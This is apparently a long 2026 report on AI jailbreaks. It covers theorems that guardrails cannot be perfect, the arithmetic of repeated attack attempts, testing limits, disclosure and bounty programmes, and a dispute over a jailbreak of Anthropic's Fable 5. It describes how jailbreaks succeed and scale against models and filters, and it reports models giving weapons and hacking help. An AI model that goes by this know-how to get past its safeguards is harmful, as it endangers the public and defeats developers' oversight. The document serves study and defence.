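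Ball and colleagues reply that flaws which look artificial in theory have often turned up later in real systems. They cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which a thief used a seemingly contrived flaw to take more than $60 million. The comparison is fair as a warning, and it would apply most directly to a model that someone had secretly trained to obey hidden instructions. Two further versions of the theorem cover such models.

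They also prove a theorem about filters that read the model's answers. It holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but it allows the definition of harm to change. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem in its own terms and shows that the construction replaces both the original model and the original test for harm. The new test counts an answer as harmful if it contains a hidden message that only enormous computation could reveal.

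This could matter for output such as a business plan whose bad effects are hard to foresee, but it matters less for the answers that most jailbreakers want. A filter can usually read instructions that a person can follow, and Ball and colleagues note that filtering is easy where harm is easy to recognise.

Their theorems cover only filters outside the model, not refusal training, and their conclusion is in favour of putting more of the judgement inside the model. The theorems also don't rule out the approach in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which looks for signs of harm in the model's internal activity. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 classifiers already do something similar.

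A theorem in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (May 2026) does apply to the model itself. It concerns a model that must exactly match one ideal response pattern on harmful inputs and another on harmless ones. It assumes that the patterns are analytic, meaning so smooth that their values in any small region determine their values everywhere else. A model that matched the harmful-input pattern exactly in one region would therefore have to follow it everywhere, including on harmless inputs.

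The argument depends heavily on the word "exactly", because a model could come extremely close to both patterns without contradicting the theorem. Real prompts are also separate points rather than continuous regions, and a smooth function can take any chosen values at a finite number of points.

### How much repeated attempts help

The arithmetic of repeated tries applies to new wordings as well as to reruns of one prompt. If each wording has a 0.1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 1,000 works is

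1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a model's refusal training, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches 95% after about 3,000 tries. This calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that the tries are independent, but usually neither assumption is true.

A model refuses some harmful requests much more reliably than others. The table compares two hypothetical models that both give harmful answers in 0.1% of single attempts. In the first, every request has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer. In the second, one request in 100 has a 10% chance and the others have none.

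| Tries per request | Requests broken, equal chances | Requests broken, unequal chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 1.0% |

A single-attempt test can't distinguish between these models. The data in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) show a milder version of the same effect. When its attack made random surface changes to prompts for a Llama model with an added defence, 3.7% of single attempts succeeded. If every request had been equally easy to break, 100 attempts at each would have broken about 98% of them, but they broke 67%. Some requests broke on almost every attempt, while many others rarely or never did.

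Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for this variation when forecasting how many requests will break after repeated tries. They assume that the chance of success varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after *N* tries then falls roughly in proportion to *N*^−*a*, where *a* depends on how many requests are very hard to break. If *a* is 0.4 and 60% of requests break within 100 tries, about 84% will break within 1,000.

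With 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues' method predicted the results of 1,000 tries to within two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 points for a simpler method. They also found that the attack that does better on a single try isn't always better after more tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that started behind another had overtaken it by the fifteenth try.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the formula. In Biroli's model, the exponent slowly increases with the number of tries, so a forecast with a fixed exponent would understate the success of a very long attack. If some requests never break, the forecast would instead overstate it. Biroli also distinguishes trying a new wording from asking for another answer to the same one, because answers to one wording share its strengths and weaknesses and so aren't fully independent tries. Biroli's predictions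 held for up to 10,000 rewordings, but only on small open models, and mostly when the "rewording" was random noise added to a model's internal version of the prompt, which users of a commercial service can't do.

All these calculations assume that the attacker learns nothing from a refusal. An attacker who adapts may do much better than the formulas predict. But a service can make retrying harder. If each try has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and the service bans an account after 20 refusals, the attacker will need about 50 accounts on average.

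### What a test with no failures can prove

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 attacks at random from a large pool and none works. If a share *q* of the pool worked, the chance of drawing none that work would be (1 − *q*)^1000. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.3%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of the pool works.

In a pool of 100 million attacks, about the size of FAR.AI's, that still allows for up to about 300,000 working ones, though the true number could be zero. To be 95% confident that no attack in the pool works, the tester would have to try 95 million.

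The calculation requires a random sample and a judge that recognises every successful attack. If the judge missed a quarter of them, the upper limit would rise from 0.3% to 0.4%. More importantly, the limit applies only to attacks in the pool, not to wordings that nobody thought to include. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites attacks by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues on 12 defences. For most of these defences, the developers had originally measured attack success rates close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded against most of them in over 90% of attempts.

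A refusal also doesn't show how close the model came to answering. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 100 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most probable next token, none gave a harmful answer. The researchers then followed the most probable alternatives at each step, judged the resulting answers, and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

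For plain requests, the hidden probability of a harmful answer was about 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21% for Mistral-7B. But when Kapoor and colleagues took the highest probability that any of 18 jailbreak templates produced, the Qwen models did worse, at 91% compared with Mistral's 78%. A low hidden probability for plain requests therefore doesn't guarantee a low one for disguised requests. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get in full for commercial models.

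### A jailbreak that exists may be too expensive to find

The best reply to the impossibility theorems is that a system can be secure even if some attacks would succeed. An attacker could guess the key to an encrypted message on the first try, but people trust encryption because guessing would normally take far too long. An existence theorem doesn't distinguish between jailbreaks that are easy to find and ones that are hard to find. In a pool of 100 million prompts, an attacker choosing at random would find a working jailbreak in about 330 tries if there were 300,000 of them, but would need tens of millions of tries if there were only one.

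In June 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a proof by its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev adapted the reasoning of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no consistent, finite set of axioms can settle every question in arithmetic. NIST says the proof does not show attackers how to find a jailbreak. Vassilev recommends constant testing, regular updates and preparation for quick recovery, so that finding new jailbreaks takes more resources than attackers have. Glukhov and colleagues also propose borrowing access controls and user monitoring from computer security.

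There is stronger evidence, however, that encryption is hard to break. Cryptographers know how many keys there are, and decades of failed attacks give them reason to think there is no quick way to find the right one. Nobody has proved that finding a jailbreak takes a minimum amount of work, and government testers with inside information have still found universal jailbreaks within hours. The claim that finding jailbreaks can be made impractical is therefore a forecast based on recent progress.

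### What would count as reliable?

No test could confirm a developer's promise that a useful general-purpose chatbot will never give a harmful answer. For policies about what a program does, undecidability results also rule out a general guarantee. A developer could keep the promise with a service that returns only texts approved in advance, but such a service could not write new answers as a language model does.

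A limit on the failure rate is more realistic than reliability for every wording. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy state which errors are acceptable, how often, in what kind of use and against which adversary. The rate means little unless the use and the adversary are specified. A model might fail once in a million ordinary conversations but once in ten against an expert, because the expert deliberately looks for the rare cases where it fails.

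Developers also can't calculate a layered system's failure rate just by multiplying the failure rates of its parts. If a model answers 1% of harmful requests and a filter independently misses 1%, one harmful request in 10,000 gets through both. But *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that models and filters tend to react to the same explicit wording. If the filter misses half of the harmful requests that the model answers, one in 200 gets through, 50 times as many.

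That study used one target model, and its most heavily disguised group had only 12 answered requests, so we can't tell from it how large the overlap usually is. Testing the model and its filters together avoids the problem, but according to *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), most jailbreak research has left out the filters.

The remaining option is to compare the attacker's costs and risks with the expected gain. If each try costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. The attacker must also pay to replace banned accounts and risks getting caught. A developer can raise these costs and risks by making attacks fail more often, detecting them sooner or limiting retries. This standard works well for crimes such as phishing, where the gain from one answer is small and criminals can turn to uncensored models anyway.

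Making jailbreaks harder to find works less well for weapons that could kill thousands of people, because an attacker may be willing to spend almost any amount of time and money, and a single success could be enough. The effort also falls mainly on the person who finds the jailbreak. Once that person shares the wording, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer patches it.

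## Who should be told about a new jailbreak, and when should it be published?

Someone who finds a working jailbreak has to decide whom to tell, how much to reveal and when. Many people who find flaws in ordinary software handle the same decision through coordinated disclosure. They tell the vendor privately, allow a limited time for a fix, and then publish. AI companies have adopted parts of this practice for jailbreaks, but their paid programmes leave out the time limit, and some large developers have no suitable way to receive a report.

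### How coordinated disclosure works for software

The agreed period of secrecy, called an embargo, gives the vendor time to fix a flaw before attackers can learn about it from the published report. Its deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry. If finders had to wait for the vendor's permission to publish, the vendor could leave the flaw in place for years while its customers assumed they were safe.

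When Anthropic's models find flaws in other people's software, the company notifies the project's maintainers privately and gives them time to issue a fix before the details come out (Anthropic, 2026). Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, it aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch is released.

When a flaw in a shared component affects dozens of vendors, the finder can report it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988 its staff have received reports, helped the affected vendors coordinate their fixes, and published advisories once the fixes were out. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue for a similar system for AI, because no single vendor can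 suppress a finding indefinitely under such a system.

### Where jailbreaks don't fit

Coordinated disclosure is simplest when one vendor is responsible for the flaw, but many jailbreaks work on models from several companies. The maintainer of a shared software component can write one fix for everybody, whereas each developer has to make its own patch for a jailbreak, and the embargo has to last until the slowest one has finished. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of fixing a jailbreak within 90 days, independently of the others. Four developers will all meet the deadline about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and twelve will all meet it about 7% of the time. If any developer misses it, the finder has to keep waiting or publish while some models are still exposed.

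Companies build other firms' models into their products, often without telling the public. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that this makes it hard to list everyone who should be told about a flaw.

A 90-day embargo would give both Sangfor and Anthropic plenty of time to update their classifiers, since Sangfor can do it in a day and Anthropic took about three weeks over Fable 5's. It is much harder to confirm that the jailbreak no longer works, because a lightly reworded version may still succeed. The finder and the company therefore need to agree on a measure, such as the share of variants blocked over a stated number of tries, or they may disagree about whether the embargo should end.

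Publishing a jailbreak after it is fixed is safer in one respect than publishing a fixed software flaw, because a company that runs its own model patches it for every user at once, while many people are slow to install software updates and remain exposed. But once a jailbreak template is published, attackers can rework the mechanism it reveals, and the template may still work on other companies' models. Downloaded copies of open-weight models never receive the patch, so they will still be vulnerable however long publication is delayed.

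The evidence in a report can be dangerous too. To prove that a weapons jailbreak works, the finder has to show answers that contain weapons instructions. Those instructions stay dangerous after the developer patches the jailbreak, whereas a demonstration of a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once everyone has installed the fix.

### Where finders can report a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the reporting routes at five large developers in August 2026. The Google, Meta and SpaceXAI entries below come from their comparison, as do the terms of Anthropic's cyber programme. The other entries come from the companies' own pages.

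| Route | Jailbreaks accepted | Payment | Confidentiality | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bio bounty | Universal, biology only, from approved applicants | $50,000, less for partial success | Covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages | Not clearly allowed |
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | Generally none | Case by case | No special terms for jailbreaks | Not addressed |
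| Anthropic's bio bounty | Universal, biology only, from approved applicants | Up to $35,000 | Covers even fixed jailbreaks | Not clearly allowed |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | None | Finder may publish after agreeing the timing | Allowed |
| Anthropic's email addresses | Any | None offered | Finder asked to agree the timing | Allowed |
| Google's in-product feedback | No form for describing a method | None | None stated | Not addressed |
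| Meta | Excluded from its flaw reporting | None | None stated | Not addressed |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Any model issue | None | None stated | Not addressed |

The companies' own descriptions of the two paid programmes mention only biology, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone who found a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons would therefore have no standing offer of payment from any of the five companies.

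In July, OpenAI (2026) made its bio bounty an ongoing programme and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The previous version, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered the full reward to the first person whose prompt, entered in a new chat, got answers to all five biology questions without triggering moderation. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays on a sliding scale, and staff grade how detailed and accurate the answers are against internal criteria. Its participants can report at any time and get free access to a test version of the latest model with its current classifiers.

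OpenAI has since raised its top payment for ordinary software flaws much further, to $172,000 with bonuses, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. That is more than three times the jailbreak reward, but it applies only to exceptional findings. The usual basic reward for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT is at most $30,000, so OpenAI doesn't consistently pay more for software flaws than for jailbreaks.

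The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March excludes jailbreaks and mainly covers problems such as web pages that hijack an AI agent. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A universal jailbreak could easily meet the first condition but will often fail the second, because the developer has no single faulty line of code to correct.

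Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that a finder outside the bounties has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely. That overstates the problem at Anthropic, which welcomes jailbreak reports by email under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025). But the rules Anthropic published for its software bounty in May 2026 give a different address for these reports. A finder can't tell from the two pages which inbox the right team reads, and email has obvious drawbacks for sending a working weapons jailbreak.

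#### What the confidentiality terms cover

Both bio bounties require a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, participants can say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Neither company gives an end date for the secrecy in its public description.

Publishing a working biology jailbreak is dangerous, and publishing the test questions would spoil the test. But neither reason justifies hiding the fact that someone found a universal jailbreak in March and the developer fixed it in April. Outsiders need that kind of information to know how often these safeguards fail.

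Anthropic treats software flaws differently. It sets itself a target of 30 or 45 days when it reports flaws to others, but no deadline when others report flaws to it. Quartz (2026) reported in May that the company had relaxed the rules for Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos cybersecurity model. These partners can now share their findings with regulators, industry groups and the public if they follow responsible-disclosure standards.

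It is also unclear whether bounty participants can warn other developers. In its general policy, Anthropic asks anyone whose finding affects several AI services to report it to each of them, and promises never to restrict such reports. Yet its NDA for bounty participants covers "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities". Someone whose template works on both Claude and Gemini would have to ask Anthropic which rule applies before telling Google.

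The cyber programme has none of these restrictions. Anthropic runs it on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Quartz (2026) reported the plan for the programme in July, after the US government had suspended access to Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber than biology because of outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

The timing supports them, but there are other possible reasons. Security researchers expect to publish their findings, and Anthropic needs their goodwill. Leaked instructions for a biological weapon would also be harder to counter than most leaked hacking techniques, because a software update can't stop a pathogen. This could justify stricter secrecy about prompts and answers in biology, but not about whether a jailbreak existed.

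#### Developers that leave jailbreaks out

Google has said that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies on reporting tools inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Research on patches partly supports both sides, since Peng and colleagues stopped most close variants using a few examples, but Sangfor had to retrain its classifier for each new mechanism. A developer can use a report to block that particular jailbreak within a month, even if a complete solution takes years.

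Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's tools. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which gives no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. Another is a form for reporting illegal content, but Google says it may take no action on these reports. Both are for complaints about a single answer, so a finder can't use them to explain a template that produces hundreds of harmful answers.

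According to the same account, Meta excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability reporting. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes problems with its models from its bounty and directs people to a safety email address.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits makes some developers slow to acknowledge reports, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who warned of this in 2024. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. This shows that developers worry about liability, but not that any has ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. Ignoring reports would be legally risky anyway, because the sender keeps a dated copy.

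#### Legal protection for testers

Testing for jailbreaks usually means breaking a developer's rules, because the tester has to ask for prohibited material. Longpre and Appel add that terms of service may also ban reverse engineering or automated data collection, and that reading such bans broadly discourages research. They propose a safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that the researchers broke its rules for testing.

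Anthropic's safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks. The policy is for technical flaws in Anthropic's websites and other systems, and it excludes adversarial testing of the company's models. The same page invites people to report jailbreaks, so Anthropic seems unlikely to sue someone who does. Still, a cautious researcher would want the protection in writing, and Anthropic alone decides who has acted in good faith.

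The promise also covers only legal action, and an independent tester is more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit. Anthropic's approved bounty participants get a separate version of the model for authorised testing, which should largely remove this risk, but someone who sends 179 weapons requests through an ordinary account is still exposed to it.

### One template and many inboxes

Barton-Cooper, the independent researcher whose template was tested on 23 models, discovered it by accident. In the summer of 2025, Barton-Cooper was building a system to detect AI agents that secretly work against their users, and needed realistic examples of such behaviour. The system included a long prompt that got models to write these examples, and Barton-Cooper planned to publish the prompt with the rest of the code.

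On September 9, Barton-Cooper began to wonder whether someone could misuse the prompt. After two or three hours of changes, it worked as a jailbreak on one model. Within about three days, it had worked on three of the four leading models tried, without being adjusted for each one. If the code had been released as planned, anyone with a few hours could have made the same changes.

Barton-Cooper started reporting the jailbreak that month, using official channels where they existed and personal contacts where they didn't. Coordinating the reports became a large part of the work because the developers had very different reporting routes and awkwardly overlapping restrictions. In October, Barton-Cooper sent screenshots of several harmful answers, including a redacted guide to building a chemical weapon, to SpaceXAI's safety address and received only an automated reply.

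SpaceXAI didn't answer the report, but it may have acted on it, since its Grok models later became much more resistant to the template. Still, a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether to wait, send more evidence or warn the public. By the time Barton-Cooper published the results in 2026, some developers had fixed the jailbreak, while others had released new models that were still vulnerable to it.

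Contacts help but don't solve the problem. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. Gleave reports that these developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. This is only the finders' account, and a developer who receives many exaggerated reports has reason to question severity. A shared standard of proof would help both sides.

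### Pliny's withheld technique

For years, Pliny the Liberator published jailbreaks immediately, as with GPT-4o, and became known for it. In July 2026, Pliny withheld a technique and claimed it was universal.

No one has independently verified that claim. Outsiders can't count how many requests a private template works on. Pliny may well have such a technique, given the earlier record, but someone who makes a dramatic claim that nobody can check also risks very little.

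Barton-Cooper also kept a template private, but published the set of requests, the scoring rule and the results for each model, and offered the full version to affected developers and government AI safety institutes. Most readers still can't repeat the test, but an institute could, so a finder can withhold a dangerous prompt and still let others check that it exists.

Telling developers about a jailbreak is a separate decision from publishing it. Developers can't patch a jailbreak they don't know about, and anyone else who discovers it can use it for as long as it works.

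### How much to publish

#### The full prompt

Publication can force a developer to act. OpenAI patched the GPT-4o prompt that Pliny had posted on X, while Barton-Cooper's private email to SpaceXAI got no personal reply. Publication also reaches defenders whom nobody would have told privately, and it lets other researchers check whether the jailbreak works as well as its finder says.

But the prompt reaches attackers at the same moment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. A deadline would put similar pressure on a developer without giving such a group the prompt. Finders can also share attacks privately with other defenders.

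This reply is weaker when a developer has no working inbox, because a private deadline has no effect on a company that never reads the message. It also matters much less for mild harms, since a prompt that makes a chatbot swear does little harm if it is public for a week before it stops working.

#### The results without the prompt

Someone who finds a jailbreak can instead publish which models failed and how often, describe the technique in general terms, and withhold the prompt's wording. The public then learns that a safeguard is weak, and developers can compare their models with competitors'. Barton-Cooper took this approach partly because other researchers had already published every technique in the template, so a general description gave attackers little new information.

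Even so, Barton-Cooper worried that a reader might reconstruct the prompt, since a list of the right techniques would save an attacker some searching. To reduce this risk, Barton-Cooper reported tests of six components by number instead of name, so readers learn that the combination matters but not how to build it. Removing one component made no difference, while removing another nearly disabled the jailbreak on several models.

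Publishing results for named models can also direct attackers to the weakest one. But attackers can find a weak model by trying a few, whereas customers and governments rarely test models themselves. A more serious drawback is that outsiders have to trust the finder's numbers. Independent testers with access to the full prompt can largely solve that problem if they publish their results.

#### Nothing

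Permanent secrecy makes most sense for jailbreaks that elicit help with weapons capable of mass harm. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores lower than a public one. If the mechanism behind a jailbreak will take years to fix, even a partial description could help attackers until then.

The main weakness of this argument is that someone else may find the same jailbreak. Pliny published a prompt for GPT-5.2 that used a framing similar to Barton-Cooper's, and neither had copied the other. If other people discover a given mechanism at an average rate of *r* times a year, the chance that at least one of them has found it after *t* years is

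1 − *e*^(−*rt*).

If other people independently find a jailbreak at an average rate of once a year, the chance that at least one of them has found it is about 22% after 90 days and 63% after a year. Nobody has published a measured rate for jailbreaks, and it probably varies widely, with obvious combinations found much more often than elaborate ones. But at any rate above zero, secrecy protects people less and less over time unless a developer is using that time to make a fix.

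Secrecy also hides a developer's failure to fix a jailbreak. If only the finder and the developer know about it, nobody else can ask why it still works a year later. Governments could be told privately, but the public terms of the two bio bounties contain no exception for that.

For most serious jailbreaks, it seems best to publish the results without the prompt, after a fix or a set deadline. This keeps pressure on developers and withholds the part attackers need most. For jailbreaks that help with biological weapons, there is a good case for withholding even the general description of the technique, but a much weaker one for hiding that the jailbreak existed or how long the fix took.

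### Proposals for a shared reporting system

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper summarised by Longpre and Appel, recommends that people who find flaws use a standard report. Its 34 authors include specialists in machine learning, law and security. The report should give the system's name, the time of the test, steps to reproduce the problem, and the policy that the output violates. For flaws in a model's answers, it should also give how often the bad output appears across relevant prompts. This would be particularly useful for jailbreaks, since a developer might otherwise dismiss a report after failing to reproduce the problem a few times.

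They also ask developers to offer bounties for a wide range of flaws, accept anonymous reports, and replace the company email address with a proper reporting system. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, set the embargo for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

#### FLARE-AI

The open-source tool FLARE-AI implements part of this plan. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes a survey of 12 existing reporting systems, which collect different information, classify harms differently and don't share reports with one another. The tool's developers estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

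FLARE-AI replaces those forms with one. It has six required fields, with up to 30 for people who want to give more detail, and shows only the questions that apply. The tool then suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive the report. One of the first questions is whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the tool directs the person to the authorities instead of accepting the material, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence.

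The tool was still a demonstration when it came out in July 2026. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it directly. For the rest, it produced a file and a list of suggested recipients. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as sending reports straight into CERT/CC's process, but Zhu and colleagues only name CERT among the intended recipients and don't say which connections already work. Zhu and colleagues consulted Anthropic and Google while designing the tool, but that did not commit either company to act on the reports.

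The tool makes reports easier to send, but developers can still ignore them. Wide distribution is also a particular risk for jailbreaks, because a full template can leak from any organisation that receives it. A careful finder might therefore send everyone the summary and give the prompt only to the developers that have to fix the vulnerability.

#### A clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade each jailbreak against criteria agreed with all the leading developers, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. When the embargo ended, the organisation would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund the developers provide, and release statistics on how often each model fails and how long fixes take.

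The clearing house would have helped Barton-Cooper considerably, since one submission could have started the disclosure period for every developer on the same day. But it would also hold the world's best collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it a target for theft. Developers would pay for the bounties and help write the grading criteria, so the organisation would need some protection from their influence. The identity checks also conflict with Longpre and Appel's call for anonymous reports. As a compromise, the clearing house might accept anonymous reports but check the identity of anyone who wants to be paid.

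Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask for changes that each developer could make now. They want NDAs to expire, at least for general descriptions, and to allow finders to warn governments and other affected companies. They also say developers should publish their grading criteria, let an independent expert hear appeals, and accept reports all year on every kind of serious harm.

Parts of this list were already in place when Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote it. OpenAI and Anthropic run their bio bounties all year, and Anthropic's cyber programme lets finders publish and warn other companies. Anthropic has also published draft grading criteria for cyber jailbreaks. Developers have an arrangement to share information about flaws through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much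 developers use this arrangement.

The rest is still a proposal. Neither bio bounty has public terms that let participants reveal a jailbreak without permission once it has been fixed, and the clearing house doesn't exist. CERT/CC could do some of the clearing house's work, but it would need specialists who can judge whether an answer about a pathogen is accurate, and developers willing to accept a deadline they don't set.

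## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

Anyone who coordinates jailbreak reports has to decide which ones are urgent, but in June 2026 AI companies and governments had no agreed way to do that. That month, the US government treated a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a threat to national security, while Anthropic called it minor. The public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with several partners, but the scale's first step is to judge the same point on which the government and Anthropic disagreed.

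### Pliny's claim

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and passed sensitive requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations for defensive security work. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

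CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that testers inside and outside Anthropic spent 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. But CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from a Washington think tank, notes that the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's safety documentation. Both reports can be right if AISI's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

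Soon after the release, Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described an attack that used several AI agents and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that what Pliny did wasn't a jailbreak. It said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. According to Anthropic, Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models and doesn't disable the separate classifiers. The company added that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

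This definition was much narrower than the one Anthropic used three weeks later, which covers getting past any safeguard, including trained refusals. Pliny probably did jailbreak Fable 5 by the later definition, though the model's answers may have been useless to an attacker.

### Amazon's report and the export order

A different technique led to the suspension. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5 that week and found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. They promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so that day, adding that he was concerned about the hacking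 abilities of all the leading models.

On June 12, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model within 90 minutes. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. As quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*,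 recorded the cutoff with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute and got its first error at 9:59 p.m.

The next day David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or take the model down. Anthropic's new classifier later took more than two weeks, so Anthropic could probably have only taken the model down, not fixed the jailbreak, within 90 minutes.

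The government relaxed the order in stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

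### The government's reasons

The letter cited the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. It relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies. An expert consulted by Reuters said the Commerce Department had never used the law this way. Other experts questioned whether the law applied, because customers use these models remotely and export rules don't generally cover remote access.

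Sacks made the fullest public case that the jailbreak was serious. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that Fable 5's guardrails were all that separated a consumer product from Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so a way around those guardrails could hardly be minor. A White House official also said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, had looked at Amazon's findings.

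The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the export limits. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this when discussing the jailbreak with the company. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos than the government had approved. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute, though Sacks denied any connection.

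Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. A week after the order, a report published by Rep. Liccardo's office noted that the government had given no official explanation. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

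### Anthropic's reasons, and what the report showed

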